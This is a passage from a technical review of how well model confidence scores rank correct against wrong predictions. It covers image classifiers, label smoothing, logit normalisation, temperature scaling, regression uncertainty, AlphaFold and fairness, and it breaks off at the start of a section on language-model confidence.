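Few methods have clearly beaten this baseline. When Galil and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to 11 ImageNet networks, with 30 runs per image, AUROC fell for every network, by between 0.007 and 0.023. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites a finding by Feng and colleagues that some networks trained specifically to abstain rank their predictions better by softmax probability than by their purpose-built confidence output. Ensembles tend to improve on a single network, as they did in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, but they take several times as much compute to run.

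### 523 image classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured how well the largest softmax probability ranked the predictions of 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. On CIFAR-10, which is easier, it was between 0.92 and 0.94.

Models differed much more in how accurate their most confident predictions were. One vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was 99% accurate on its most confident 47% of predictions and 95% accurate on its most confident 80%. Only vision transformers reached 99% accuracy on more than 30% of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had the lowest AUROC of all 523 models and did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. Yet it had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC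 than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer that exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%.

Cattelan and Silva's risk-coverage curve for EfficientNet-V2-XL shows that at low coverage, the error rate rises as the confidence threshold gets stricter. The model's most confident predictions are therefore less accurate than the ones just below them. The photographs and their labels can't be the cause, because when Cattelan and Silva gave the same predictions a different confidence score, a user could accept 55.3% of them with an error rate of 2%.

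Across all 523 models, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence ranked predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC. Within families of similar networks, the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some and negative in others. It was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNet-V2 models. Choosing the most accurate model in a family can therefore improve the ranking or worsen it. Calibration can also be a poor guide to ranking. Among 28 XCiT models, the ones with better AUROC tended to have worse ECE.

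Of the training methods, knowledge distillation helped most. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they used distillation, and the distilled model almost always had the higher AUROC, even when the teacher had a low AUROC. Pretraining on a larger set of images tended to lower AUROC slightly.

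Vision transformers produced good rankings only when trained in certain ways, so their architecture alone doesn't explain their good results. Galil and colleagues compared seven training recipes, three that worked very well and four that didn't, and found no clear explanation for the difference. They thought advanced image augmentation (altering the training pictures) was an unlikely one, because two of the three good recipes did without it. That is evidence against augmentation causing the good rankings, but it could still have caused the bad ones. In their table, all four weaker recipes use CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion, and none of the three good recipes does. Seven recipes are too few to show that CutMix is the cause, especially as the good ones also used larger batches of images. But controlled experiments have since shown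 that another way of softening labels does damage the ranking.

### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label gives probability 1 to the recorded class and 0 to all the others. Label smoothing takes a share α of that probability and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the recorded one. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the recorded class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. Label smoothing often improves accuracy, and it is so common in ImageNet training that papers don't always mention it. EfficientNet-V2's training code uses it.

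In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch and changed only the strength of label smoothing, α. In the final 2025 version, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate on ImageNet when the networks answered for every image, but raised it when they answered only for the images they were more confident about. None of the smoothed networks could reach a 1% error rate while answering for more than a negligible share of the images.

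One of their tests shows how large the effect is among the most confident predictions. They mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. The table below covers only the accepted photographs, which resemble the training data.

| Smoothing α | ResNet-50: photographs accepted | ResNet-50: error rate | ViT-S/16: photographs accepted | ViT-S/16: error rate |
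|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 1.2% | 8,529 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 8,229 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 7,927 | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 7,618 | 3.3% |

The smoothed networks accepted fewer photographs, which should have made it easier to avoid errors, but their error rates were up to three times as high.

The same thing happened in other tasks. When networks were trained to label every pixel of a street scene, a smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road with very high confidence, while an unsmoothed network made the same mistake with much lower confidence. Xia and colleagues also trained two text classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The smoothed classifier made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident predictions. This is thin evidence about text, because it comes from only one pair of networks and very strong smoothing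 (α = 0.6). The damage was milder on two small tabular datasets, where the curves were noisy because there were few errors.

### Why smoothing changes the order

Xia and colleagues explain the damage through the network's logits, which are its raw outputs before the softmax step. During training, each step pushes the logit of a class down if its softmax probability is above the target and up if it is below. Smoothing changes the target and therefore changes the push. Write q for the true probability of class k, given the input. Subtracting the ordinary gradient from the smoothed one leaves

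extra downward push on the logit of class k = α × (q − 1/K)

For the class the network predicts, q is the probability that the prediction is correct. Smoothing therefore pushes the largest logit down harder when the prediction is more likely to be correct.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes makes predictions for two photographs with the same confidence, but the first has a 95% chance of being right and the second has a 50% chance. With α = 0.1, the extra downward push is 0.095 on the first prediction and 0.050 on the second. The first therefore loses confidence faster, even though it should rank higher.

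The contrast is even sharper with actual training labels. Smoothing adds a downward push of 0.0999 when the network's prediction matches the label, but a negligible upward push of 0.0001 when it doesn't.

Smoothing shrinks every target in the same way, so a network that matched the smoothed targets perfectly would rank its predictions in the same order as before. Xia and colleagues accept this objection, but their argument relies on the network fitting some inputs better than others, which real networks always do. The argument also describes the direction of each training step, which can't by itself establish where training will end up.

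They therefore checked the trained networks on test images, comparing right and wrong predictions that had the same softmax probability. In networks trained with smoothing, the wrong predictions had larger top logits than the right ones. In unsmoothed networks, the top logits were about the same for both groups. This fits the argument, and it means that the top logit of a smoothed network contains information about errors that the softmax probability leaves out.

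Distillation also replaces hard labels with softer ones, but it improves the ranking. Galil and colleagues don't identify the cause. A likely reason is that the teacher model gives an ambiguous photograph a softer target than a clear one, whereas label smoothing softens every target equally.

Galil and colleagues' table lists label smoothing in all three of the good recipes for vision transformers. If the table is right, smoothing doesn't always ruin the ranking. But Xia and colleagues searched the original papers and code for those models and found no sign of smoothing.

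### Repairing the score by normalising the logits

Users can often repair a bad ranking without retraining the network. Cattelan and Silva leave the predictions alone and replace the softmax probability with a score computed from the logits z:

score = largest value of (z_k − μ) / ‖z − μ‖_p

Here μ is the mean of the logits. The p-norm ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, each raised to the power p. The user tries a few whole numbers for p on some labelled images and keeps the one with the lowest AURC. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 images were enough to get close to the best result.

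Suppose a network with 1,000 classes produces these logits for two photographs, with all the other logits at zero.

| | Two largest logits | Largest softmax probability | Normalised score (p = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 10 and 8 | 0.85 | 0.945 |
| Photograph B | 12 and 10 | 0.88 | 0.935 |

Softmax ranks B above A, but the normalised score reverses that order. The two largest logits differ by 2 in both cases, but the normalised score depends mainly on their ratio, which is closer to 1 for B.

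Cattelan and Silva tested this on 84 ImageNet classifiers and found considerable gains for 58 of them. The next table gives their results for EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16, an older and less accurate network whose softmax probabilities already rank well. The measure is the rescaled excess AURC, which is 1 for a random order and 0 for the oracle order.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
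|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| The same, with temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same, with temperature fitted to AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised largest logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalising the logits removed 62% of EfficientNet-V2-XL's excess and raised its AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87, but it made VGG16's ranking slightly worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend checking the new score on labelled data and going back to the softmax probability if the new score doesn't help.

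After these repairs, the more accurate of two models almost always had the better AURC. This is partly because AURC depends on accuracy, but the coverage each model could achieve at a fixed selective accuracy also followed its overall accuracy closely. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and good ranking in the 523-model study may therefore come from the softmax score rather than the predictions themselves.

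Xia and colleagues found that normalisation brought their smoothed networks close to the unsmoothed ones, and made little difference to networks trained without smoothing. They argue that it helps smoothed networks because it lowers the score of predictions with unusually large top logits, which are more often wrong in those networks. They prove that if the logits are positive, adding the same amount to every logit lowers the normalised score without changing the softmax probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the formula above, because subtracting the mean cancels any amount added to every logit. But they also argue that in practice mainly the few largest logits move together, as they do between photographs A and B.

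Cattelan and Silva think instead that models whose confidence ranks their predictions badly are underconfident and spread too much probability over hundreds of very unlikely classes. Raising the logits to a power almost removes the small ones' effect on the score. Xia and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why right and wrong predictions would be affected differently.

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, at least, the unlikely classes seem to have caused most of the problem, as Cattelan and Silva suggest, though the results don't answer that objection. The gap between the two largest logits doesn't depend on the unlikely classes or on the size of the top logit (the gap is the same for photographs A and B). Using this gap alone gave 91% of the improvement that normalisation did.

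### Easy images late in training

Ordinary training without label smoothing can also worsen the ranking of the most confident predictions. Geifman and colleagues saved snapshots of a network during 250 passes through the CIFAR-100 training images. They measured excess AURC separately for the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence and the 5,000 with the lowest.

The ranking of the less confident half kept improving until the end of training, but the ranking of the more confident half improved only until about the 130th pass and then got worse. The final network was one of the worst snapshots at ranking the more confident half, which is the half someone would be relying on if they acted only on the most confident predictions.

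Geifman and colleagues think this happens because networks learn easy images first. They think later training changes the network mainly to fit the hard images, where the loss is still large, and that this disturbs the scores of the easy ones. They compare this to overfitting. For the 100 test images with the highest confidence, the network's predictions were correct after about 25 passes through the training data, and its confidence levelled off after about 80.

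Their remedy keeps the final network's predictions but averages the confidence that earlier snapshots give to each predicted class. With 30 snapshots, taken from 40% of the way through training onwards, excess AURC fell by 22% on CIFAR-100, 11% on a set of house-number photographs, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. The predictions stayed the same, so all of this improvement came from better ranking. The method even improved the ranking of an ensemble, by 12% on CIFAR-100. Its main drawback is that every snapshot must be run on each new image.

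### How temperature scaling can reorder predictions

Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 lowers the largest softmax probability, and a temperature below 1 raises it. This never changes the predicted class, but it can change how predictions rank by confidence.

In a four-class task, suppose image C has logits (4, 2, −20, −20) and image D has logits (6, 2, 2, 2). For image C, the predicted class leads by 2, and only one other class has a non-negligible probability. For image D, the predicted class leads by 4, but the other three classes tie for second.

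| Temperature | Confidence for C | Confidence for D | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.999 | D |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.948 | D |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.711 | C |

The order flips at a temperature of about 1.82. At very low temperatures, only the second-largest logit matters besides the largest, so the ranking depends on the gap between those two, which is 2 for C and 4 for D. At very high temperatures, all the logits matter, so the ranking depends on the gap between the largest logit and the average of all of them, which is 12.5 for C and 3 for D.

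In a task with 1,000 classes, a high temperature therefore gives more influence to hundreds of classes that the network rates as very unlikely. A low temperature reduces their influence, much as normalising the logits does. If those classes add mostly noise to the score, temperatures below 1 should tend to improve the ranking and those above 1 to worsen it.

Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of 523 models on 5,000 images, using the standard method of maximising the probability that the model gives to the true labels. AUROC improved for most models, and those that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1. Models with a temperature above 1 were more likely to get worse.

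Cattelan and Silva improved ranking more by choosing the temperature that gave the lowest AURC than by fitting it the usual way. Across their 84 models, the average gain on the rescaled measure was 0.058, compared with 0.037 for the usual method. The best temperatures for ranking were generally below 1.

### Do calibration methods help or harm the ranking?

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, concluded that most popular calibration methods are useless or harmful for separating right predictions from wrong ones. Their study and the one by Galil and colleagues mostly tested different things, though the findings appear to contradict each other.

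Most of the methods Zhu and colleagues tested change how the network learns. Besides label smoothing, these include mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-110 on the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
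|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.848 |

Zhu and colleagues tried five such methods on four networks with each of the two CIFAR datasets. In all 40 comparisons, average AUROC was lower than with ordinary training. Some differences were tiny, and for mixup on CIFAR-100 most were no larger than the variation between training runs. Label smoothing on CIFAR-10 had the clearest effect, lowering AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 on every network.

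These methods did improve calibration. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%, and focal loss to 1.6%. If a network is too confident on average, lowering confidence across all its predictions, including the correct ones, can improve calibration. But if confidence falls more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, the ranking gets worse even as calibration improves.

Zhu and colleagues also report that temperature scaling didn't improve the ranking, which disagrees more directly with Galil and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two studies used networks with opposite faults. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident, and an overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, where Galil and colleagues found that AUROC tended to fall. Many of the ready-made ImageNet models were trained with label smoothing or similar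 methods, which leave a network underconfident, so it needs a temperature below 1. Cattelan and Silva likewise found that underconfident models gained most from adjusting the score.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to look for "flat minima", settings of a network's weights where small changes barely affect its loss. They reason that correct predictions that survive such changes should exceed wrong ones in confidence by a wider margin. Combining two such methods raised ResNet-110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.938. ViT-B/32-SAM, the vision transformer that did better than EfficientNet-V2-XL at low coverage, fits this idea because it was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks flat minima. But SAM doesn't prevent the harm from label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained their ViT-S/16 networks with it, and the strongest smoothing still tripled the error rate among the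 accepted photographs.

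## Regression: does a small predicted uncertainty mean a small error?

Regression models predict quantities, such as a price or a melting point. Their predictions are almost never exactly right, so the size of the error matters. Confidence is usually given as an uncertainty, and a smaller uncertainty means higher confidence. In most experiments, predictions with small uncertainties have smaller errors on average, but the uncertainty is a much weaker guide to the error of any single prediction.

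### Where the uncertainty comes from

A neural network can output two numbers for each input, a predicted mean μ and a variance v. Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction*, describe how to train such a network when nobody has measured the noise. For a training example with true value y, the loss is

½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

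A larger variance v shrinks the penalty for a large error but raises the logarithm, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts large variances only where its errors tend to be large.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions is another common measure of uncertainty. In bootstrapping, each member learns from a different random resample of the training data. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network. If each member also outputs a variance, the usual total uncertainty is the average of those variances, which represents noise in the data, plus the variance of the predicted means, which represents uncertainty about the model.

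A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. Its predicted variance is small close to the training inputs and grows with distance from them. In the standard version, once the settings are fixed, this variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the values measured there, so it can't show that one region is noisier than another.

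### The best predictions to keep

Even a model that knew the true average outcome for every input would make errors, because outcomes vary around that average. The conditional variance measures this variation at a given input. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, prove that under squared error the best selective rule predicts the true average and answers only where the conditional variance is at most some threshold λ. This is Chow's rule with expected squared error as the loss.

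A real model's predicted mean is usually biased to some extent, which changes the best order. Write σ²(x) for the conditional variance, m(x) for the true average and f(x) for the prediction. Then

expected squared error at x = σ²(x) + (m(x) − f(x))²

Suppose input A has a conditional variance of 1 and a prediction 2 away from the true average, while input B has a conditional variance of 4 and a prediction equal to the true average. A has the lower conditional variance, but its expected squared error is 1 + 2² = 5, compared with 4 for B.

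Denis and colleagues work out how much worse a real model does than the ideal rule. One part of the gap is the squared bias, averaged over the inputs the model answers. The rest comes from inputs that it answers when it should abstain, or the reverse. Each of these adds the difference between its conditional variance and λ, so mistakes close to the threshold add little.

Whether bias spoils the ranking in practice depends on how the model estimates its uncertainty. With unlimited data, the value of v that minimises the loss above is the expected squared error around μ, which includes the squared bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, object that this makes the data look noisier than they are. That is a fault when estimating how much of the uncertainty more data could remove, but it helps selective prediction, because predictions should be ranked by the sum of noise and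 squared bias.

The spread of an ensemble has the opposite weakness. It can be small even when the error is large, because members with the same bias agree on a wrong value. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on an artificial curve. For inputs below 0.4, the curve is almost free of noise but hard to learn, and above 0.4 it is noisier but simple. Regularisation, which discourages complicated functions, kept the networks from fitting the difficult part. There the predicted variance was much larger than the true noise, but the ensemble's spread stayed low. Ranking these predictions by spread alone would have rated some badly wrong ones as reliable.

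### Why perfect uncertainties rank single errors loosely

Suppose a model's uncertainties are exactly right, and predictions A and B have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. B's expected squared error is four times A's, but A will still often have the larger error.

To find out how often, write the two errors as Z₁ and 2Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. A has the smaller absolute error when |Z₁| < 2|Z₂|. Now plot |Z₂| on the horizontal axis and |Z₁| on the vertical axis. The joint density of two independent standard normals depends only on the distance from the origin, so the angle between the horizontal axis and the line to the plotted point is equally likely to take any value from 0 to π/2. The condition |Z₁| < 2|Z₂| means that the tangent of this angle is below 2. The probability is therefore

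arctan 2 ÷ (π/2) = (2/π) arctan 2 ≈ 0.70

The more certain prediction has the larger error about 30% of the time, even though both uncertainties are correct. If B's standard deviation is r times A's, the same argument gives a probability of (2/π) arctan r that A has the smaller error.

| Ratio of the standard deviations | Chance that the surer prediction has the smaller error |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% |
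| 1.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 94% |

Predicted uncertainty is a much more reliable guide to average error than to the error of a single prediction. With 100 predictions like A and 100 like B, the mean absolute errors would be close to 0.8 and 1.6, and the first group's would almost certainly be lower. The uncertainties can therefore help a user who accepts many predictions, even though someone choosing the less uncertain of two predictions would often pick the one with the larger error.

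Small ensembles make the ranking even less reliable, because a few members give a poor estimate of the spread. Pernot warns in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) that an uncertainty estimated from fewer than ten members is itself very uncertain. For example, if the members' predictions are normally distributed and their true spread is twice as large for one input as for another, an ensemble of five would still rank the two inputs in the wrong order about 10% of the time.

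### Confidence curves and what to compare them with

A confidence curve shows how the error of the remaining predictions changes as one removes the most uncertain ones. The error is usually the mean absolute error or the root mean squared error (RMSE). A confidence curve is the risk-coverage curve drawn from right to left, and computer vision researchers call it a sparsification plot. The curve falls if the uncertainty is useful and stays roughly flat if the uncertainty is unrelated to the errors.

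Researchers usually compare the curve with an oracle curve, made by removing the predictions with the largest actual errors first. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and lower is better. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) formally defines AUSE, dividing both curves by the mean absolute error of the full test set.

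They also computed AUSE for perfect uncertainties, taken from the formula that generated their artificial data. Perfect uncertainties scored 0.23 when the noise varied between inputs, and an ensemble of five networks matched them almost exactly. They scored 0.59 when the noise was the same everywhere, because the uncertainties were all equal and couldn't rank the predictions. An AUSE well above zero is therefore not evidence of bad uncertainties.

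An AUSE close to zero isn't evidence of good predictions either. On another of their datasets, the outcome followed one of two curves at random, with very little noise. The ensemble's AUSE was 0.007, close to a perfect ranking, probably because it predicted the midpoint between the curves. Its error was then always about half the distance between them, which the network could learn, so it could predict the size of its error very well but not the direction.

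Another common measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the uncertainties and the absolute errors. It is 1 if both put the predictions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using it, but some of the correlations they report look mistaken. They give −0.04 for the ensemble with an AUSE of 0.007, which indicates a nearly perfect ranking, and such a ranking can't have a correlation near zero.

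Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, argues that the oracle is the wrong standard for uncertainties that describe the spread of possible errors. To match the oracle, a prediction with twice the uncertainty of another would always need the larger error. But a large uncertainty allows small errors as well as large ones. Pernot puts the rank correlation between valid uncertainties and error sizes at only about 0.5. This figure must depend on the data, since the table above shows errors are much easier to rank when uncertainties differ by a factor of ten.

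Pernot's alternative is a simulated reference curve. For each test prediction, one draws a random error from a distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the stated uncertainty, then computes a confidence curve from these errors. Repeating this several hundred times gives an average curve and a 95% band. If the real curve stays inside the band, the real errors are consistent with the stated uncertainties. Pernot recommends RMSE because the average reference curve then doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution used to simulate the errors.

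On 1,000 artificial predictions with valid uncertainties, the real curve matched the reference but was far from the oracle. Pernot then kept the uncertainties but drew all the errors from a single distribution, and the curve no longer fell.

Comparison with the reference curve depends on the scale of the uncertainties as well as their order. In one of Pernot's examples, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) made 2,040 predictions in a materials dataset on diffusion. Its uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large, and the total gap between its curve and the reference was 9.5, when chance would rarely produce more than 1.1. Dividing every uncertainty by 1.4 reduced the gap to 0.77, within the range expected by chance. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order, so the original mismatch came from the scale. Someone who cares only about the ranking should correct the scale before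 comparing the curves.

A Gaussian process on the same data had a problem that rescaling couldn't fix. Its curve was flat while the most uncertain 10% of predictions were removed, and became erratic after about 65% had been removed. The uncertainties were therefore least useful for ranking the most confident third of the predictions.

### Experiments on tables, molecules and polymers

The broadest test, in Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen's *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (2023), covers 69 tabular datasets from fields such as finance, health care and the natural sciences. They fitted boosted decision trees to each dataset and measured how much the mean squared error fell when the model answered only half the inputs. The error fell by about 45% on average with uncertainties from bootstrapping, but by only 10.8% with the "plug-in" variance that Denis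 and colleagues proposed.

The plug-in method fits a second model to the squared errors that the first model makes on its training data. An overfitted model makes smaller errors on that data than on new inputs, so the second model learns the wrong pattern. The 10.8% figure probably exaggerates how badly the method ranks predictions, because Pugnana and colleagues counted the improvement as zero whenever a method's coverage was more than five percentage points below the target. The plug-in method met that limit in only about 41% of runs.

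Scalia and colleagues compared ensembles, bootstrapping and Monte Carlo dropout on QM9, a standard dataset of molecular properties. Ensembles and bootstrapping consistently did better than dropout.

In *POINT²*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for ten properties of polymers. They compared neural networks that use dropout to quantile random forests, which estimate the whole range of likely outcomes rather than just the average. The table shows results for three of the properties, averaged over five ways of describing a polymer to the model.

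| Property | Test polymers | Forest: RMSE | Dropout network: RMSE | Forest: rank correlation | Dropout network: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass transition temperature (°C) | 1,442 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 0.344 | 0.256 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 342 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.405 | 0.114 |
| Permeability to CO₂ (log scale) | 151 | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.361 | 0.079 |

The dropout networks were more accurate on all three properties, but their uncertainties were worse at ranking the errors. The forests' correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 look weak compared with a maximum of 1, but much better compared with Pernot's 0.5. With only 151 test polymers, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.1, so small differences between methods on the permeability data mean little.

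### Noise, disagreement or both?

When each member of an ensemble outputs a variance, a user can rank predictions by the average predicted noise, by the disagreement between members, or by a total that combines the two. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) compared many versions of all three scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*.

A proper scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution, and the penalty is lowest, on average, when the prediction is the true distribution. Each rule has its own formulas for noise, disagreement and total uncertainty. For squared error, the noise is the average predicted variance, and the disagreement is twice the variance of the predicted means. The logarithmic rule penalises predictions that give a low probability density to the value that occurs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares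 the whole predicted distribution with that value.

The table shows the main versions' prediction-reject ratios for selective prediction, averaged over several datasets. Lower is better, and the standard deviations are about 0.007.

| Score used for ranking | Squared error | CRPS | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.320 | 0.318 | 0.323 |
| Average predicted noise | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
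| Disagreement between members | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.397 |

The total did best under every rule, as expected if both noise and a wrong mean contribute to the error. The choice of rule made almost no difference to the total but a large difference to the disagreement. The logarithmic formula divides the disagreement by the predicted noise, so if the members disagree equally about two inputs, the noisier one gets the lower uncertainty, even though its errors are likely to be larger. This probably explains the poor result of 0.397.

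Disagreement was the best score for a different task, detecting inputs unlike the training data. Under the squared-error rule, disagreement was higher for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the total and 71% for the noise. The score that best detects unfamiliar inputs may therefore not be the best for ranking errors on familiar ones.

### Gas turbines

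A model can also learn to predict the size of its error directly. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) did this for nitrogen oxide emissions. They trained their network to output a confidence between 0 and 1 that matches exp(−|error|/5), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls as the error grows.

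The emissions measurements came from only one turbine, and there the confidence ranked errors well. The mean absolute error was 0.202 for all predictions, 0.117 for the most confident half and 0.070 for the most confident tenth. It fell at each of the nine steps from all predictions to the most confident 10%.

The model's purpose, however, is to predict emissions for 56 other turbines that have no such measurements. Potts and colleagues used the network's internal representation to measure each input's distance from the labelled training data. On the other turbines, average confidence fell from 0.59 for the closest inputs to 0.45 at a distance of about 9. Beyond that, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.48 up to the largest distance, about 16. The averages at the largest distances are noisy because they come from few inputs, but a threshold on confidence would not reliably exclude the most unfamiliar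 inputs.

Potts and colleagues report that the model was less confident on the other turbines, with much wider prediction intervals. This is reassuring about the average level of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the most confident predictions on those turbines have the smallest errors. Checking that would require emissions measurements. The study also combines several signals into a trust score. About 45% of the inputs assessed from the other turbines were rated high-trust, and emissions measurements would also be needed to show that the predictions for these inputs have smaller errors.

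### AlphaFold's very confident regions

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. It gives each residue (an amino acid in the chain) a confidence score called pLDDT, usually from 0 to 100. *Fold or flop* (2026) explains that a separate part of the network learns to predict how well the distances between nearby atoms will match an experimental structure. The score therefore concerns only local accuracy. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) tested the score on 10,215 protein chains held out of training and found it well calibrated.

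Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with crystal structures from a public database. They laid each predicted structure over the experimental one and measured the distance between matching backbone carbon atoms in ångströms (Å). A typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Share wrong by more than 2 Å |
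|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Higher-confidence bands had lower error, but one in ten of the residues predicted with very high confidence was still wrong by more than 2 Å. Some difference between a prediction and a crystal structure is unavoidable because proteins bend and crystals constrain them. When Terwilliger and colleagues measured this by comparing pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, only 5% of atoms differed by more than 2 Å.

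The table implies that about two thirds of the residues wrong by more than 2 Å had a pLDDT above 90, because so many residues scored that high. A user who checked only the lower-scoring residues would miss these errors. The proportion would be different across all human proteins, where only 36% of residues score above 90.

Part of the problem is that pLDDT predicts errors in local distances, while the table shows errors in atom positions. If AlphaFold gets each half of a protein right but puts the halves at the wrong angle, the local distances are still correct even though many atoms are far out of place. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent the predictions to fit the experimental structures, the errors shrank in every confidence band.

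Local details could be wrong too, including the arrangement of side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains were arranged differently from the deposited structure, and 7% clearly conflicted with the experimental data. For the pairs of experimental structures, the figures were 6% and 2%.

### When answering less makes a group worse off

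A confidence curve for the whole population can fall while the error for one group rises. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) reports this in a dataset of patients' annual medical expenses. As the model made predictions for fewer patients, its mean squared error fell for women, who were the majority, and rose for men.

They then built an artificial example to show how this can happen. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise. The variance of the noise is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ for the majority, who make up 90% of people, and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) for the minority. The noise therefore increases with X₂ for the majority and decreases with X₂ for the minority.

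The model's inputs don't include group membership, so the conditional variance it uses is a weighted average of the two groups' variances, 0.1X₁ + 0.12X₂ + 0.015. This increases with X₂, which is correct only for the majority. The table gives the mean squared error implied by these formulas when the model predicts the true average.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for everyone | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
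| Answer for 42%, ranked by X₁ and X₂ | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.082 |
| Answer for 42%, ranked by X₁ only | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

If the model isn't given group membership, ranking by both inputs is the best possible rule for the whole population, so the harm to the minority isn't due to a badly estimated variance. Ignoring X₂ makes the score less informative overall, but abstaining then helps both groups.

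Suppose a model computes its predictions and uncertainties from some summary of the input. Shah and colleagues prove that the reversal can't happen if, among inputs with the same summary, the outcome has the same mean and variance in every group. In the example, this condition holds when the summary is X₁ alone, but not when it is X₁ and X₂ together.

Under the condition, the expected squared error for anyone in any group equals the variance that the model uses to rank them. Lowering the threshold removes the people with the highest variances from each group, so the average error of those who remain can't rise. Real data will rarely meet the condition exactly, so Shah and colleagues also propose training methods that push a network towards it. These methods require each person's group label during training, but not when the model is in use.

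## Language models: stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process does not produce a single confidence score for the whole answer, so users have to construct one. They can combine the token probabilities, prompt the model for a confidence estimate, or generate several answers and measure how often they agree.

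### The probability of the answer's tokens

Before writing each token, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. A long answer has a low product even if every token was likely, so many methods take the geometric mean instead. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on predicting whether AI-written code works, calls this the length-normalised sequence probability. For an answer of T tokens,

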